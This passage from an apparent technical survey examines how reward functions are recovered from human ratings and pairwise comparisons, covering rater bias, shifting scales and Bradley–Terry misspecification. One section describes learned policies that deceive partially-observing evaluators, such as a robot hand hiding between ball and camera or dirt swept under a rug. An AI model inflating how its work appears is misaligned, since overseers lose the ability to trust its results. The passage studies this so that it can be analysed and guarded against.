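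to every return. The normalisation in RbRL subtracts the lowest return, so C disappears. In the ordered logit, learned boundaries can rise by C together with the returns. In rMSE, the ranks don't change. Each of these losses has exactly the same value before and after the change, however many ratings there are and however noisy they are.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door, and the episode ends when it does. Each step of wandering has a reward of −2 and each step towards the door has a reward of −1, with no discounting. A person watches ten-step clips and rates wandering "bad" and walking to the door "good".

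| | True reward | Reward plus 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of wandering (rated "bad") | −20 | 10 |
| Ten steps towards the door (rated "good") | −10 | 20 |
| Whole episode: reach the door in ten steps | −10 | 20 |
| Whole episode: wander until time runs out after 100 steps | −200 | 100 |

Both reward functions fit the ratings equally well, but an agent trained on the second would avoid the door. A rating of "bad" only places a clip below other clips of the same length, although White and colleagues value ratings as a measure of absolute quality. The agent receives 0 reward once an episode is over, so to decide whether to prolong the episode, it needs to know whether a step is worth more or less than 0.

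Varying clip length helps only if people rate clips by their total reward. *MAVRL* (2026), which combines several types of feedback, simulates ratings from a clip's return divided by its length. Adding a constant c to the reward at each step then raises every clip's score by c, and shifting the learned rating boundaries by c again leaves the predicted ratings unchanged.

When the data don't determine the constant, it has to be set some other way. Christiano and colleagues set the mean reward to zero. The penalty on squared rewards in R4 has a similar effect, because among reward functions that differ only by a constant, the one with mean zero has the smallest sum of squares. With a mean of zero, any step that is better than average makes the episode worth prolonging, whether or not the person would agree.

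Clips that include the end of an episode can reveal the constant. Suppose the robot reaches the door after four steps, and the program gives each of the remaining six steps a reward of 0. The clip's return is −4 under the true reward, which is the highest of the three clips, but 8 under the shifted reward, which is the lowest. A person who gives this clip the highest grade rules out the shifted reward.

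Rating whole episodes of different lengths works for the same reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories, though its reason is that people's judgements of segments don't match the sums of rewards well. According to the paper, this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit. Designers can also give all episodes the same length, so that the constant no longer affects the choice of policy. Knox and colleagues suspect that this problem is part of the reason researchers so often use fixed-length episodes.

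### Certain outcomes and gambles

Knowing the order of the returns is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not once chance is involved. Suppose a person rates three outcomes "bad", "neutral" and "good", and their true returns are 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent can have the neutral outcome for sure, or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the good outcome and a 60% chance of the bad one. The neutral outcome is better, because its return is 0.5 and the gamble's expected return is 0.4. Cubing the returns gives 0, 0.125 and 1. The ratings stay the same, but the gamble is now better, because its expected return is still 0.4 and the neutral outcome's return is only 0.125.

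Even with error-free ratings, the neutral outcome can have any value v between 0 and 1. For any gamble between the other two outcomes, some reward functions consistent with the rated order therefore assign a higher expected reward to the gamble, and others to getting the neutral outcome for certain.

Cubing works here because each outcome has its own final step, whose reward can change independently of the others. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that rewards can't be changed this freely when the same steps occur in many combinations. If two reward functions put all conceivable infinite trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, their returns must be affine transformations of each other. An error-free ordering of the trajectories then also determines the ratios of the distances between their returns.

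The cleaning robot shows how this can happen. With true rewards of 0.4 for sweeping and 0.6 for mopping, three sweeps are exactly as good as two mops, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Even error-free ratings can nearly determine this ratio. If returns are undiscounted and the boundary between "bad" and "good" is 50.1, then 125 sweeps are "bad" and 126 are "good", while 83 mops are "bad" and 84 are "good". Any order-consistent reward function must give 84 mops a higher return than 125 sweeps, and 126 sweeps a higher return than 83 mops. The ratio of the sweeping reward to the mopping reward must therefore lie between 0.659 and 0.672, and the true ratio is 0.667.

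Few people could tell 125 sweeps from 126, and a short clip shows only a few steps. Skalse and Abate also point out that most conceivable trajectories are impossible in any particular environment. If the environment is a tree, with only one path to each state, the returns can undergo any transformation, as in the gamble.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Choosing a language model is a similar gamble, because the developer doesn't know which prompts users will send. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always select the model the developer would prefer if it learns only which of two responses is better.

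The proof needs two models that differ on two prompts, with each model giving the better response to one of them. Two developers disagree about which prompt matters more but agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical. Any algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

Ratings add some information, because a common scale allows comparisons between prompts, but the problem remains even if the ratings contain no noise. Suppose two prompts are equally common. One model gives a "good" response to the first and a "bad" response to the second, while another gives two "neutral" responses. If "bad" is worth 0 and "good" is worth 1, the first model averages 0.5 and the second averages v, the value of "neutral", which the ratings don't determine. Whitfill and Slocum make the related point that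 on ordinary rating scales, a score of 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully one fifth as good as a 5.

Noise could in principle reveal the size of the differences, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that it does in practice. People will nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements the same importance. Most data sets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, so they don't show how often people would choose each one.

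Their remedy is to ask how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other. The program fits the reward by minimising

(r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

where w is the amount the person would pay to get response y′ to prompt x instead of response y. With enough answers, this selects the preferred model, provided that each additional dollar is worth the same to the person. The method leaves a separate constant for each prompt undetermined. This is harmless because the model doesn't choose its prompts, whereas the robot in the earlier example could choose when to end its episode.

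Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who said that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. In one experiment, people also said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts. Training with the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training with the amounts selected the preferred model in 92% of them.

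The benefit was less clear in full training. The model trained with amounts favoured the preferred response about as often as the one trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when the researchers weighted each case by the amount (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on differences of style. We would expect this pattern if the amounts direct training towards important cases. But people never actually paid, so the amounts may not reflect what they would give up.

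### When no sum of step rewards fits

A person may judge a whole episode in a way that no sum of rewards can reproduce. Suppose a robot can clean a floor with bleach, with ammonia, with both or with neither. Either product alone cleans the floor, but together they produce toxic gas. The person rates the two trajectories that use one product "good" and the other two "bad". If each product has a fixed reward, both rewards must be positive, because using one product is better than using neither. Using both would then have the highest total reward, but the person rated it "bad". No order-consistent reward function exists unless the state records which product the robot has already used.

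Attitudes to risk can cause the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such a person with a concave function of the total, which makes each additional unit worth less than the last. The theorem about conceivable trajectories implies that no step reward can reproduce the standard functions of this kind in every environment. The best action under such a function may depend on how much the agent has already earned, but an agent that maximises summed rewards can ignore past earnings.

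*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the learned reward for a step depend on what happened earlier. Its models learn from labels on whole trajectories, and they recovered such rewards accurately in the paper's experiments. However, if rewards can depend on the whole history, the program can assign any return to any trajectory by adjusting the reward for its last step, so the squared returns of the cleaning robot become possible again.

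*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) does not use step rewards. A person gives each episode a score from 0 to K − 1, and the probability of each score depends on known features of the episode, with a separate set of weights for each score. The agent maximises the expected score, which treats the scores as equally spaced. The best policy may need to remember the whole episode, but searching for it often takes too much computation, so they suggest searching only among policies without memory.

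Elahi and colleagues state a theorem that the agent's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. As stated, the bound is infinite because it divides by the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is always zero. This is because adding the same vector to the weights of every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which also means the weights are not identifiable. The expected score is unaffected because it depends only on the probabilities. Fixing one score's weights at zero would remove this ambiguity.

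### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain possible

Most methods pick one reward function that fits the data and train a policy as if it were the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proposes considering all the reward functions that fit the data and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across them. The loss is how much lower the chosen policy's expected return is than the best policy's.

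In the example above, the sure, neutral outcome has an unknown value v between 0 and 1. Always taking it can lose almost 0.4 compared with the gamble if v is close to 0, while always gambling can lose almost 0.6 if v is close to 1. An agent that takes the sure outcome with probability q loses at most 0.4q if v is low and at most 0.6(1 − q) if v is high. The worst-case loss is smallest when these limits are equal, at q = 0.6. The robust policy therefore takes the sure outcome 60% of the time and loses at most 0.24. Someone who considered all values of v equally likely would always take the sure outcome, because its average value of 0.5 is higher than the gamble's 0.4. The paper minimizes the worst-case loss instead because the data don't provide probabilities for v.

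The calculation works only because the worst and best outcomes have fixed returns of 0 and 1. Without a limit on the rewards, multiplying them by a large number could make the worst-case loss arbitrarily large. The paper limits each reward to between 0 and 1 and gives all episodes the same length, so an unknown constant causes no problem.

The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. In a small driving task with six pieces of feedback, the difference between the two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 under the reward functions consistent with that feedback. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the feedback didn't establish which policy was better. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. An estimate based on an arbitrarily chosen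 reward function from the same set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

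## Raters who bend, shift or do not share the scale

A policy that does well under every reward function compatible with the ratings is safe only if the true reward is one of them, and a wrong assumption about the rater can exclude it. The guarantees so far assume that one person applies one fixed scale to the true return of everything they see. Real raters stretch their scales, differ from each other in the scales they use, and change them. Sometimes they have no settled opinion or misjudge what happened. More ratings correct some of the resulting errors, but in other cases they only increase the confidence a program assigns to a wrong reward function.

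### A bent scale

In a widely used model that Janowski and Pinson proposed in 2015, a rating is the true reward of an action, plus a fixed bias for that action, plus noise. Suppose the best action is worth 0.8 and the next best 0.7, but the person underrates the first by 0.2 and overrates the second by 0.1. The average ratings are then 0.6 and 0.8. With more ratings, the program becomes more likely to identify the wrong action as the best, and even the order of the rewards can't be recovered. If the bias were the same for every action, the rewards could be recovered up to an additive constant.

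Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, reject this model because they expect people to recognise the best action on average, whatever their biases. They write a rating as h(r, ε), a function of the true reward r and normal noise ε, and require its mean to increase with r. In their example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and

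h(r, ε) = r² + r² ε|ε|

The mean rating is r², so rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get average ratings of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Squaring the reward shrinks the differences between poor actions and stretches those between good ones. Ji and colleagues describe this as rating bad things even lower and good things even higher, but r² is below r everywhere between 0 and 1.

If the program doesn't know the bend, even unlimited ratings give it only the order of the rewards. That is enough in a contextual bandit, the paper's setting, where the agent takes a single action in each situation, but not in longer tasks where the person rates single steps and the program adds up the ratings. For example, two steps worth 0.6 each are better than steps worth 1 and 0.1, but squaring the values reverses the order, with totals of 0.72 and 1.01. Bending the return of a whole trajectory does less harm. If the ratings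 are noise-free, it only moves the class boundaries, so a loss based on order keeps the same minimisers.

A bend can also slow learning. If the noise in each rating has standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose an action worth r would be rated r² without noise. To distinguish it from a worthless action, r² must exceed the standard error, so r must be larger than about √σ/n^(1/4). With σ = 1 and 10,000 ratings, an action worth 0.1 is barely distinguishable. Ji and colleagues prove that the loss in expected reward can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), in which case halving it takes 16 times as many ratings instead of four times as many.

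The paper's example doesn't quite support this, because its noise shrinks together with r². For an action worth 0.1 and ε with variance 1, each rating has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.017, so a hundred ratings are plenty. Choosing the action with the highest average would then have a loss of order 1/√n. The slow rate comes from the algorithm, which subtracts a penalty based on the largest noise at any reward and replaces negative results with zero. The paper states that the penalty makes no difference, which is true only if poor actions have noisy ratings too.

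The same algorithm does worse when some actions have very few ratings. It can keep choosing a bad action however large the data set is, because a few unusually high ratings make the action look good and a penalty based on the variance alone is too small to offset them. An algorithm that is given the full distribution of the noise does converge on the best action.

When comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model without any bend, the corresponding loss is at most of order 1/√n. However, the bound contains an exponentially growing factor, which is already about 22,000 with 100 state-action pairs and rewards of up to 1. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better than ratings when the ratings are strongly biased.

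This sets biased ratings against unbiased comparisons. When Ji and colleagues apply the same bend to both, the advantage disappears. For two actions whose bent rewards lie between 0 and 1, they find that

n_rate/n_pref < 0.25σ²

where n_rate and n_pref are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action. A direct calculation for normal noise gives a ratio closer to σ². If the bent rewards differ by a small amount, n ratings estimate the difference with a standard error of 2σ/√n and n comparisons with one of about 2/√n. The two methods therefore break even at σ = 1, not at σ = 2. This hardly changes the conclusion, because ratings that stay between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

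The assumed noise in the comparisons matters more. Even when one action is at the top of the scale and the other is at the bottom, this Bradley–Terry rater picks the better one only 73% of the time. Comparisons could regain the advantage with a more reliable rater. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are less biased and less uncertain when they compare, but the paper doesn't measure bias or uncertainty.

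### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose two people grade trajectories from 0 to 5. Either of them would put P above Q:

| Trajectory | True return | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the strict rater grades only P and the lenient rater only Q, the pooled data contain a 3 for P and a 4 for Q. Every order-consistent reward function then ranks Q above P, so the true reward no longer minimises rMSE. The count rule in RbRL adapts to one lenient rater but not to a mix of strict and lenient raters, because it computes a single set of boundaries for everybody. Participants in the R4 study also used different numbers of grades. Strictness can matter with a single rater too. Rose and colleagues varied the boundaries of simulated raters and found that the original RbRL formula worked best at a particular strictness, which changed with the number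 of classes.

Using more raters solves the problem if they are assigned to trajectories at random. With equal numbers of strict and lenient raters, P averages 4 and Q averages 3. If 20 randomly chosen people grade each trajectory, this difference is about three standard errors. An average of increasing scales is also increasing, so average grades preserve the order of two trajectories' returns wherever enough raters would give them different grades. The distances between returns are lost because the averages also depend on where each rater sets the boundaries between grades.

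In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) allow each reviewer's scale to be any increasing function. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer scores both items, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Choosing the item with the higher score doesn't always help, because if all of one reviewer's scores are above all of the other's, the higher score shows only which reviewer is more lenient. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule always beats guessing.

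A randomised rule does. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

½ + ½ w(d)

where d is the difference between the scores and w is an increasing function between 0 and 1, such as d/(1 + d). With the grades in the table, there are two equally likely assignments. In one, P gets 3 and Q gets 4, and the rule is right 25% of the time. In the other, P gets 5 and Q gets 2, and it is right 87.5% of the time. The average is 56%. The rule works because the two score differences, −1 and +3, must have a positive sum: they add up to the strict rater's preference for P plus the lenient rater's. A difference in the wrong direction is therefore always smaller than the one in the right direction, and the rule trusts large differences more. With grades instead of continuous scores, this requires that at least one of the two people would grade the items differently.

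Wang and Shah also show that if each reviewer scores a random pair of items and all true rankings are equally likely, a method based on this rule recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only the order of the scores. Uncalibrated scores therefore contain more than an order, contrary to a common belief. The gain is small, though, and when both reviewers were perfectly calibrated in a simulation, the rule made only about a quarter fewer errors than guessing, while trusting the higher score would have made none. Comparing mean or median scores may fail to beat guessing no matter how many reviewers there are, because nearly all of them could have scales so flat that one extreme reviewer outweighs them.

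If each grade is labelled with its rater, a program can avoid mixing scales by drawing each rMSE sample from one person's grades, or by fitting separate boundaries for each person in an ordered logit (and separate noise levels, if people also differ in how much their judgements vary). Trajectories graded by different raters can then be compared only if both raters graded some of the same trajectories, or if the reward model uses the same step rewards for both raters' trajectories. Otherwise, the grades do not determine the order of P and Q.

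### Standards that move

A single person's scale can also change, which health researchers call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, yet said in interviews that the programme had been beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants' standard for dogmatism had changed. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* gives the definition now in use. It comes from Sprangers and Schwartz and covers changes in a person's internal standards (recalibration), in the importance of different aspects (reprioritisation) and in the meaning of the concept (reconceptualisation).

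Suppose a person calls a robot's trajectory "good" if its return is above 5, but raises that threshold to 7 after seeing better trajectories. An early trajectory with a return of 6 is "good" and a later one with a return of 6.5 is "neutral", so the pooled grades rank the worse trajectory higher. Averaging doesn't help, because an agent improves during training, so its later trajectories always face the stricter standard.

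Kharyal and colleagues cite response shift as a reason for letting the classes in R4 change during training. A rater who wants to recognise better behaviour can add an "excellent" class above 7 and leave the boundary of "good" at 5, which keeps all earlier grades valid. The same change is harder in RbRL, where it alters both the boundaries and the rater reliability assumed in the loss. But flexible classes don't reveal a shift that the rater fails to notice. Merging "neutral" and "good" would remove the contradiction in the example, but it would also remove all information about order within the merged class.

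Howard and colleagues proposed asking people to rate their earlier state again by their present standard. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* describes a patient who rated his pain 8 out of 10 before treatment and 5 afterwards, then decided that the first rating should have been 6. On his present scale, the pain had fallen by one point, not three. The obvious weakness is that the patient has to remember the earlier pain. A study of how people answer such questions is titled *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*.

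Reward learning has an advantage here, because a rater can watch old clips again and regrade them. If the new grades are higher or lower but in the same order, the person is using the scale differently, and the program can translate old grades into new ones. If the order has changed, perhaps because the person now cares more about mopping than about sweeping, the reward function has changed. The old grades then describe a reward the person no longer holds, and having more of them would not help.

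### Answers without a settled opinion

People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one participant in the PRISM data set rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from genuine preferences, from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever they notice, and from errors such as careless reading.

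In PRISM, when the same person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 240 of 673, but some of the paired requests differed in content, so some of the differences in ratings may be justified. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17% had ratings more than 30 points apart.

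Random answers are harmless in the long run if they are equally common for all trajectories. Suppose a share q of the answers to a trajectory is random, with mean u, and the considered answers have mean m. The average rating is then

(1 − q)m + qu

If the share of random answers and their mean are the same for every trajectory, the expected rating still rises with the rating a trajectory deserves, so enough data will recover the correct order. If half the answers are random, the program needs roughly four times as many ratings. But raters may answer randomly more often when behaviour is harder to judge. Suppose one trajectory deserves a 70 and always gets considered answers, while another deserves an 80 but gets random answers half the time, with a mean of 50. Their average ratings approach 70 and 65, which is the wrong order, and more ratings won't correct it.

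Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' consistency is also related to how harmful they judge requests to be. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could by itself produce such a difference, so the inconsistent raters weren't necessarily wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing highly inconsistent raters leads to better reward models.

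Consistency checks also miss differences between raters who each apply their own criteria consistently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Collecting more answers would give a more precise estimate of the average of their two reward functions, but that average may not match either person's, so clearer instructions would help more.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

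Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same responses from a language model. For people, the two kinds of feedback disagreed in 59% of 500 cases. The breakdown is less alarming than the total:

| Ratings and choice | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but a clear choice | 27.5% |
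| Different ratings, but an "equal" choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% |

An error-free rater who prefers one response will still rate both equally if they fall into the same class, so only the last two rows of the table conflict with a single error-free rater. Differences between people could explain much of this conflict. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the question caused about as much disagreement as changing the person.

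Some of the disagreement may still be systematic. In one example, people who compared two responses favoured the denser one, while people who rated them marked it down for not following the instructions. If comparing and rating make people weigh qualities differently, each has its own true reward, and unlimited data of each kind would correctly recover two different functions.

The measured gains from each kind of feedback also depend on whether evaluators rate or compare responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the gains were about 4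 points for the model trained on comparisons and about 5 for the one trained on ratings.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person with a perfectly stable scale can still be wrong about the facts. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people gave positive feedback because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only between the ball and the camera. A program that treats such feedback as accurate learns the apparent return, which is how good a trajectory looks to the person. Every result on the ladder then applies to the apparent return, and the program may not recover even the order of the true returns.

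If no policy maximises both the true and the apparent return, a policy that maximises the apparent return looks better than a truly optimal one but is worse. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that the person must then overestimate this policy more than the optimal one, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which it calls overjustification. In overjustification, the agent spends effort on making its work visible. For example, a software assistant might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to prove that it installed a program.

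The theorem concerns comparisons. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead study people who directly report the value of what they think they saw, which is closer to a rating. They ask whether a program could work out the true return if it knew what the person believed.

Suppose a cleaning robot can remove dirt, which is worth 1, or sweep it under the rug, which is worth −1. The person sees only the rug afterwards. If it is flat, they are 80% sure that the dirt is gone, and if it bulges, 10% sure. Their ratings are

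0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for a flat rug

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 for a bulging rug

A program that takes these ratings at face value gives 0.6 to every trajectory that ends with a flat rug, even if there is dirt under it. A program that is given the percentages has two equations for two unknown values and can recover 1 and −1 exactly. But if the person sees only flat rugs, there is only one equation, and hiding the dirt could have any value. More ratings of flat rugs would not add a second equation, but one rating of a bulging rug would.

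Lang and Forré generalise this by describing each trajectory with a list of features, and each observation with a list of the features that the person believes are present. The true return is identifiable if every trajectory's list is a weighted sum of the believed lists.

The program has to assume what the person believes, and its assumptions may be slightly wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if the data would determine the return under the correct beliefs, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. For example, if the program assumes 90% instead of 80% for the flat rug, it infers values of 0.78 and −0.98. These calculations also require exact ratings. With grades such as "bad" and "good", each equation becomes an inequality, so even with the correct beliefs, the program could only narrow down the two values.

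## What comparison losses recover when their model of the person is wrong

Developers of language models usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons instead of ratings. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward r(y) to each response y. A response plays the part of a trajectory, but it gets a single reward for the whole text. If the annotator chose y over y′, the Bradley–Terry loss is

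−ln σ(r(y) − r(y′))

where σ is the logistic function. A chosen response that leads by 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that trails by 2 adds 2.13.

Suppose annotators choose y over y′ with probability p. By Gibbs' inequality, the expected loss for this pair is lowest when the model predicts exactly p, so the best gap is

r(y) − r(y′) = ln [p/(1 − p)]

A 75% preference for one response over another gives a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and a 90% preference gives 2.20. If people really choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, one reward function can match the best gap for every pair. Unlimited comparisons then recover the rewards up to an additive constant for each prompt, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the responses to that prompt.

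### When the gaps fit together

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 for each pair. Reward gaps add, so the odds multiply, and the model has to predict that people prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If they actually prefer A to C 80% of the time, no rewards fit all three pairs, although the majority preference in every pair is consistent with the order A, B, C.

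Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state that an exact fit is possible if and only if each response y can be given a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y against y′ equal h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data. The reward is then ln h(y). Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express the same condition using triangles of three responses. The log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A must sum to zero. In the example they sum to ln 3 + ln 3 − ln 4 ≈ 0.81. They call the average squared sum over random triangles the triangle-curl, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. A larger network can't reduce the triangle-curl, because it is a property of the preferences.

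The condition can fail even for a person who has a true reward but errs in a different way. With normal instead of logistic noise, the same two 75% preferences imply 91.1% for A over C. The condition also fails if a person follows the Bradley–Terry model but answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Preferences of 75%, 75% and 90% then become 72.5%, 72.5% and 86%, but an exact fit would need 87.4% for A over C.

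A perfect fit doesn't prove the model right. If nobody compares A with C, reward gaps of 1.10 between A and B and 1.10 between B and C fit the data exactly, and there is no evidence that the implied 90% preference rate between A and C is wrong. The model can fit any preferences if the compared pairs form no closed loop.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect data that guarantees an exact fit. If the winner of each comparison comes from one distribution and the loser independently from another, the learned reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability among winners divided by its probability among losers. A response that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers gets a reward of ln 3. A developer could do this by using a strong language model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. The reward would then measure how much more often the strong model writes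 a response than the weak one does, which need not match how good a person thinks the response is. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the winner and loser are not independent when the winner is an edited version of the loser.

### The closest model depends on the pairs

If no exact fit exists, the loss settles for a compromise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted probability q is from an actual probability p:

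KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the actual preferences and the model's predictions, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The divergence for a pair is zero only when the prediction matches the actual preference. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preferences, but which model is closest depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

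How often annotators compare each pair can reverse the order of the learned rewards. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. The table gives the best-fitting rewards, with C's reward set to zero, when annotators compare A with B more often than the other two pairs.

| Comparisons of A and B for each comparison of another pair | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
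|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0 |

If annotators compare every pair equally often, B ranks first because it beats C so clearly. A ranks first only if annotators compare it with B more than four times as often as they compare the other pairs. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change the ranking.

The pairs usually come from a language model's responses, so the probability that the model writes each response determines how much each pair counts in the loss. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four responses in two groups, where the model writes each response with a probability between 10% and 50%. In comparisons between the groups, the log-odds favour the first group on balance, yet the rewards that minimise the loss are lower on average for that group.

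*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses a different compromise. It minimises the squared errors in the log-odds and weights every pair equally, so the result no longer depends on how often annotators compare each pair. For the preferences in the table, it gives A a reward of 1.18 and B 1.96. B therefore leads by 0.78, compared with 0.44 under the Bradley–Terry loss with equal numbers of comparisons. Neither gap is the true one, because no set of rewards produced these preferences.

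Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items. They altered preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model so that no Bradley–Terry model fit them exactly, but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned rewards fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas it reached 2.8 points with the unaltered preferences.

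Even when the model of the person is correct, some sets of pairs are more informative than others. Pukdee and colleagues measure "connectivity", which is high if any two candidate reward functions that differ on the test data also differ on the training pairs. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on SHP gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF has larger reward gaps than SHP but much lower connectivity to the test data. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. Its training pairs have lower connectivity than SHP's but larger reward gaps.

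Cross-entropy losses for ratings perform the same kind of projection. The expected loss is a constant plus the divergence between the person's grade probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often the person rates each trajectory. The recovered reward therefore depends on the model of the rater built into the loss. For a rater who never errs, the closest model in the RbRL family can be one that collapses the rating classes.

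Comparisons make a wrong model easier to notice. If annotators compare all 45 pairs of ten responses, the model has to fit the results with only nine independent reward differences, so a wrong model will usually fit some pairs badly. Ratings in two grades don't provide this check, because an ordered logit can fit any frequencies strictly between 0 and 1.

### Cycles and richer representations

Three people with consistent opinions can have combined preferences that no reward function can represent. Suppose one ranks the responses A, B, C, the next B, C, A and the last C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The log-odds of these three preferences sum to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08.

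Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives all three responses the same reward. If nobody compares C with A, the model fits the data perfectly and ranks A first and C last. If nobody compares A with B, it also fits perfectly, but ranks B first and A last.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this cycle to study the effect of a reward model's internal features. The model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its embedding, and must give the same reward to responses with the same embedding. Its excess loss is how much its loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every preference probability. Dong and colleagues split this excess into two parts. The embedding loss measures the information lost by merging responses, and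 the agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any reward.

In their example, the responses have two yes-or-no features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). An embedding that keeps only the first feature merges A and C. Since A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, the merged response beats B exactly half the time, and the cycle disappears from view. Per comparison, the losses are:

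| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

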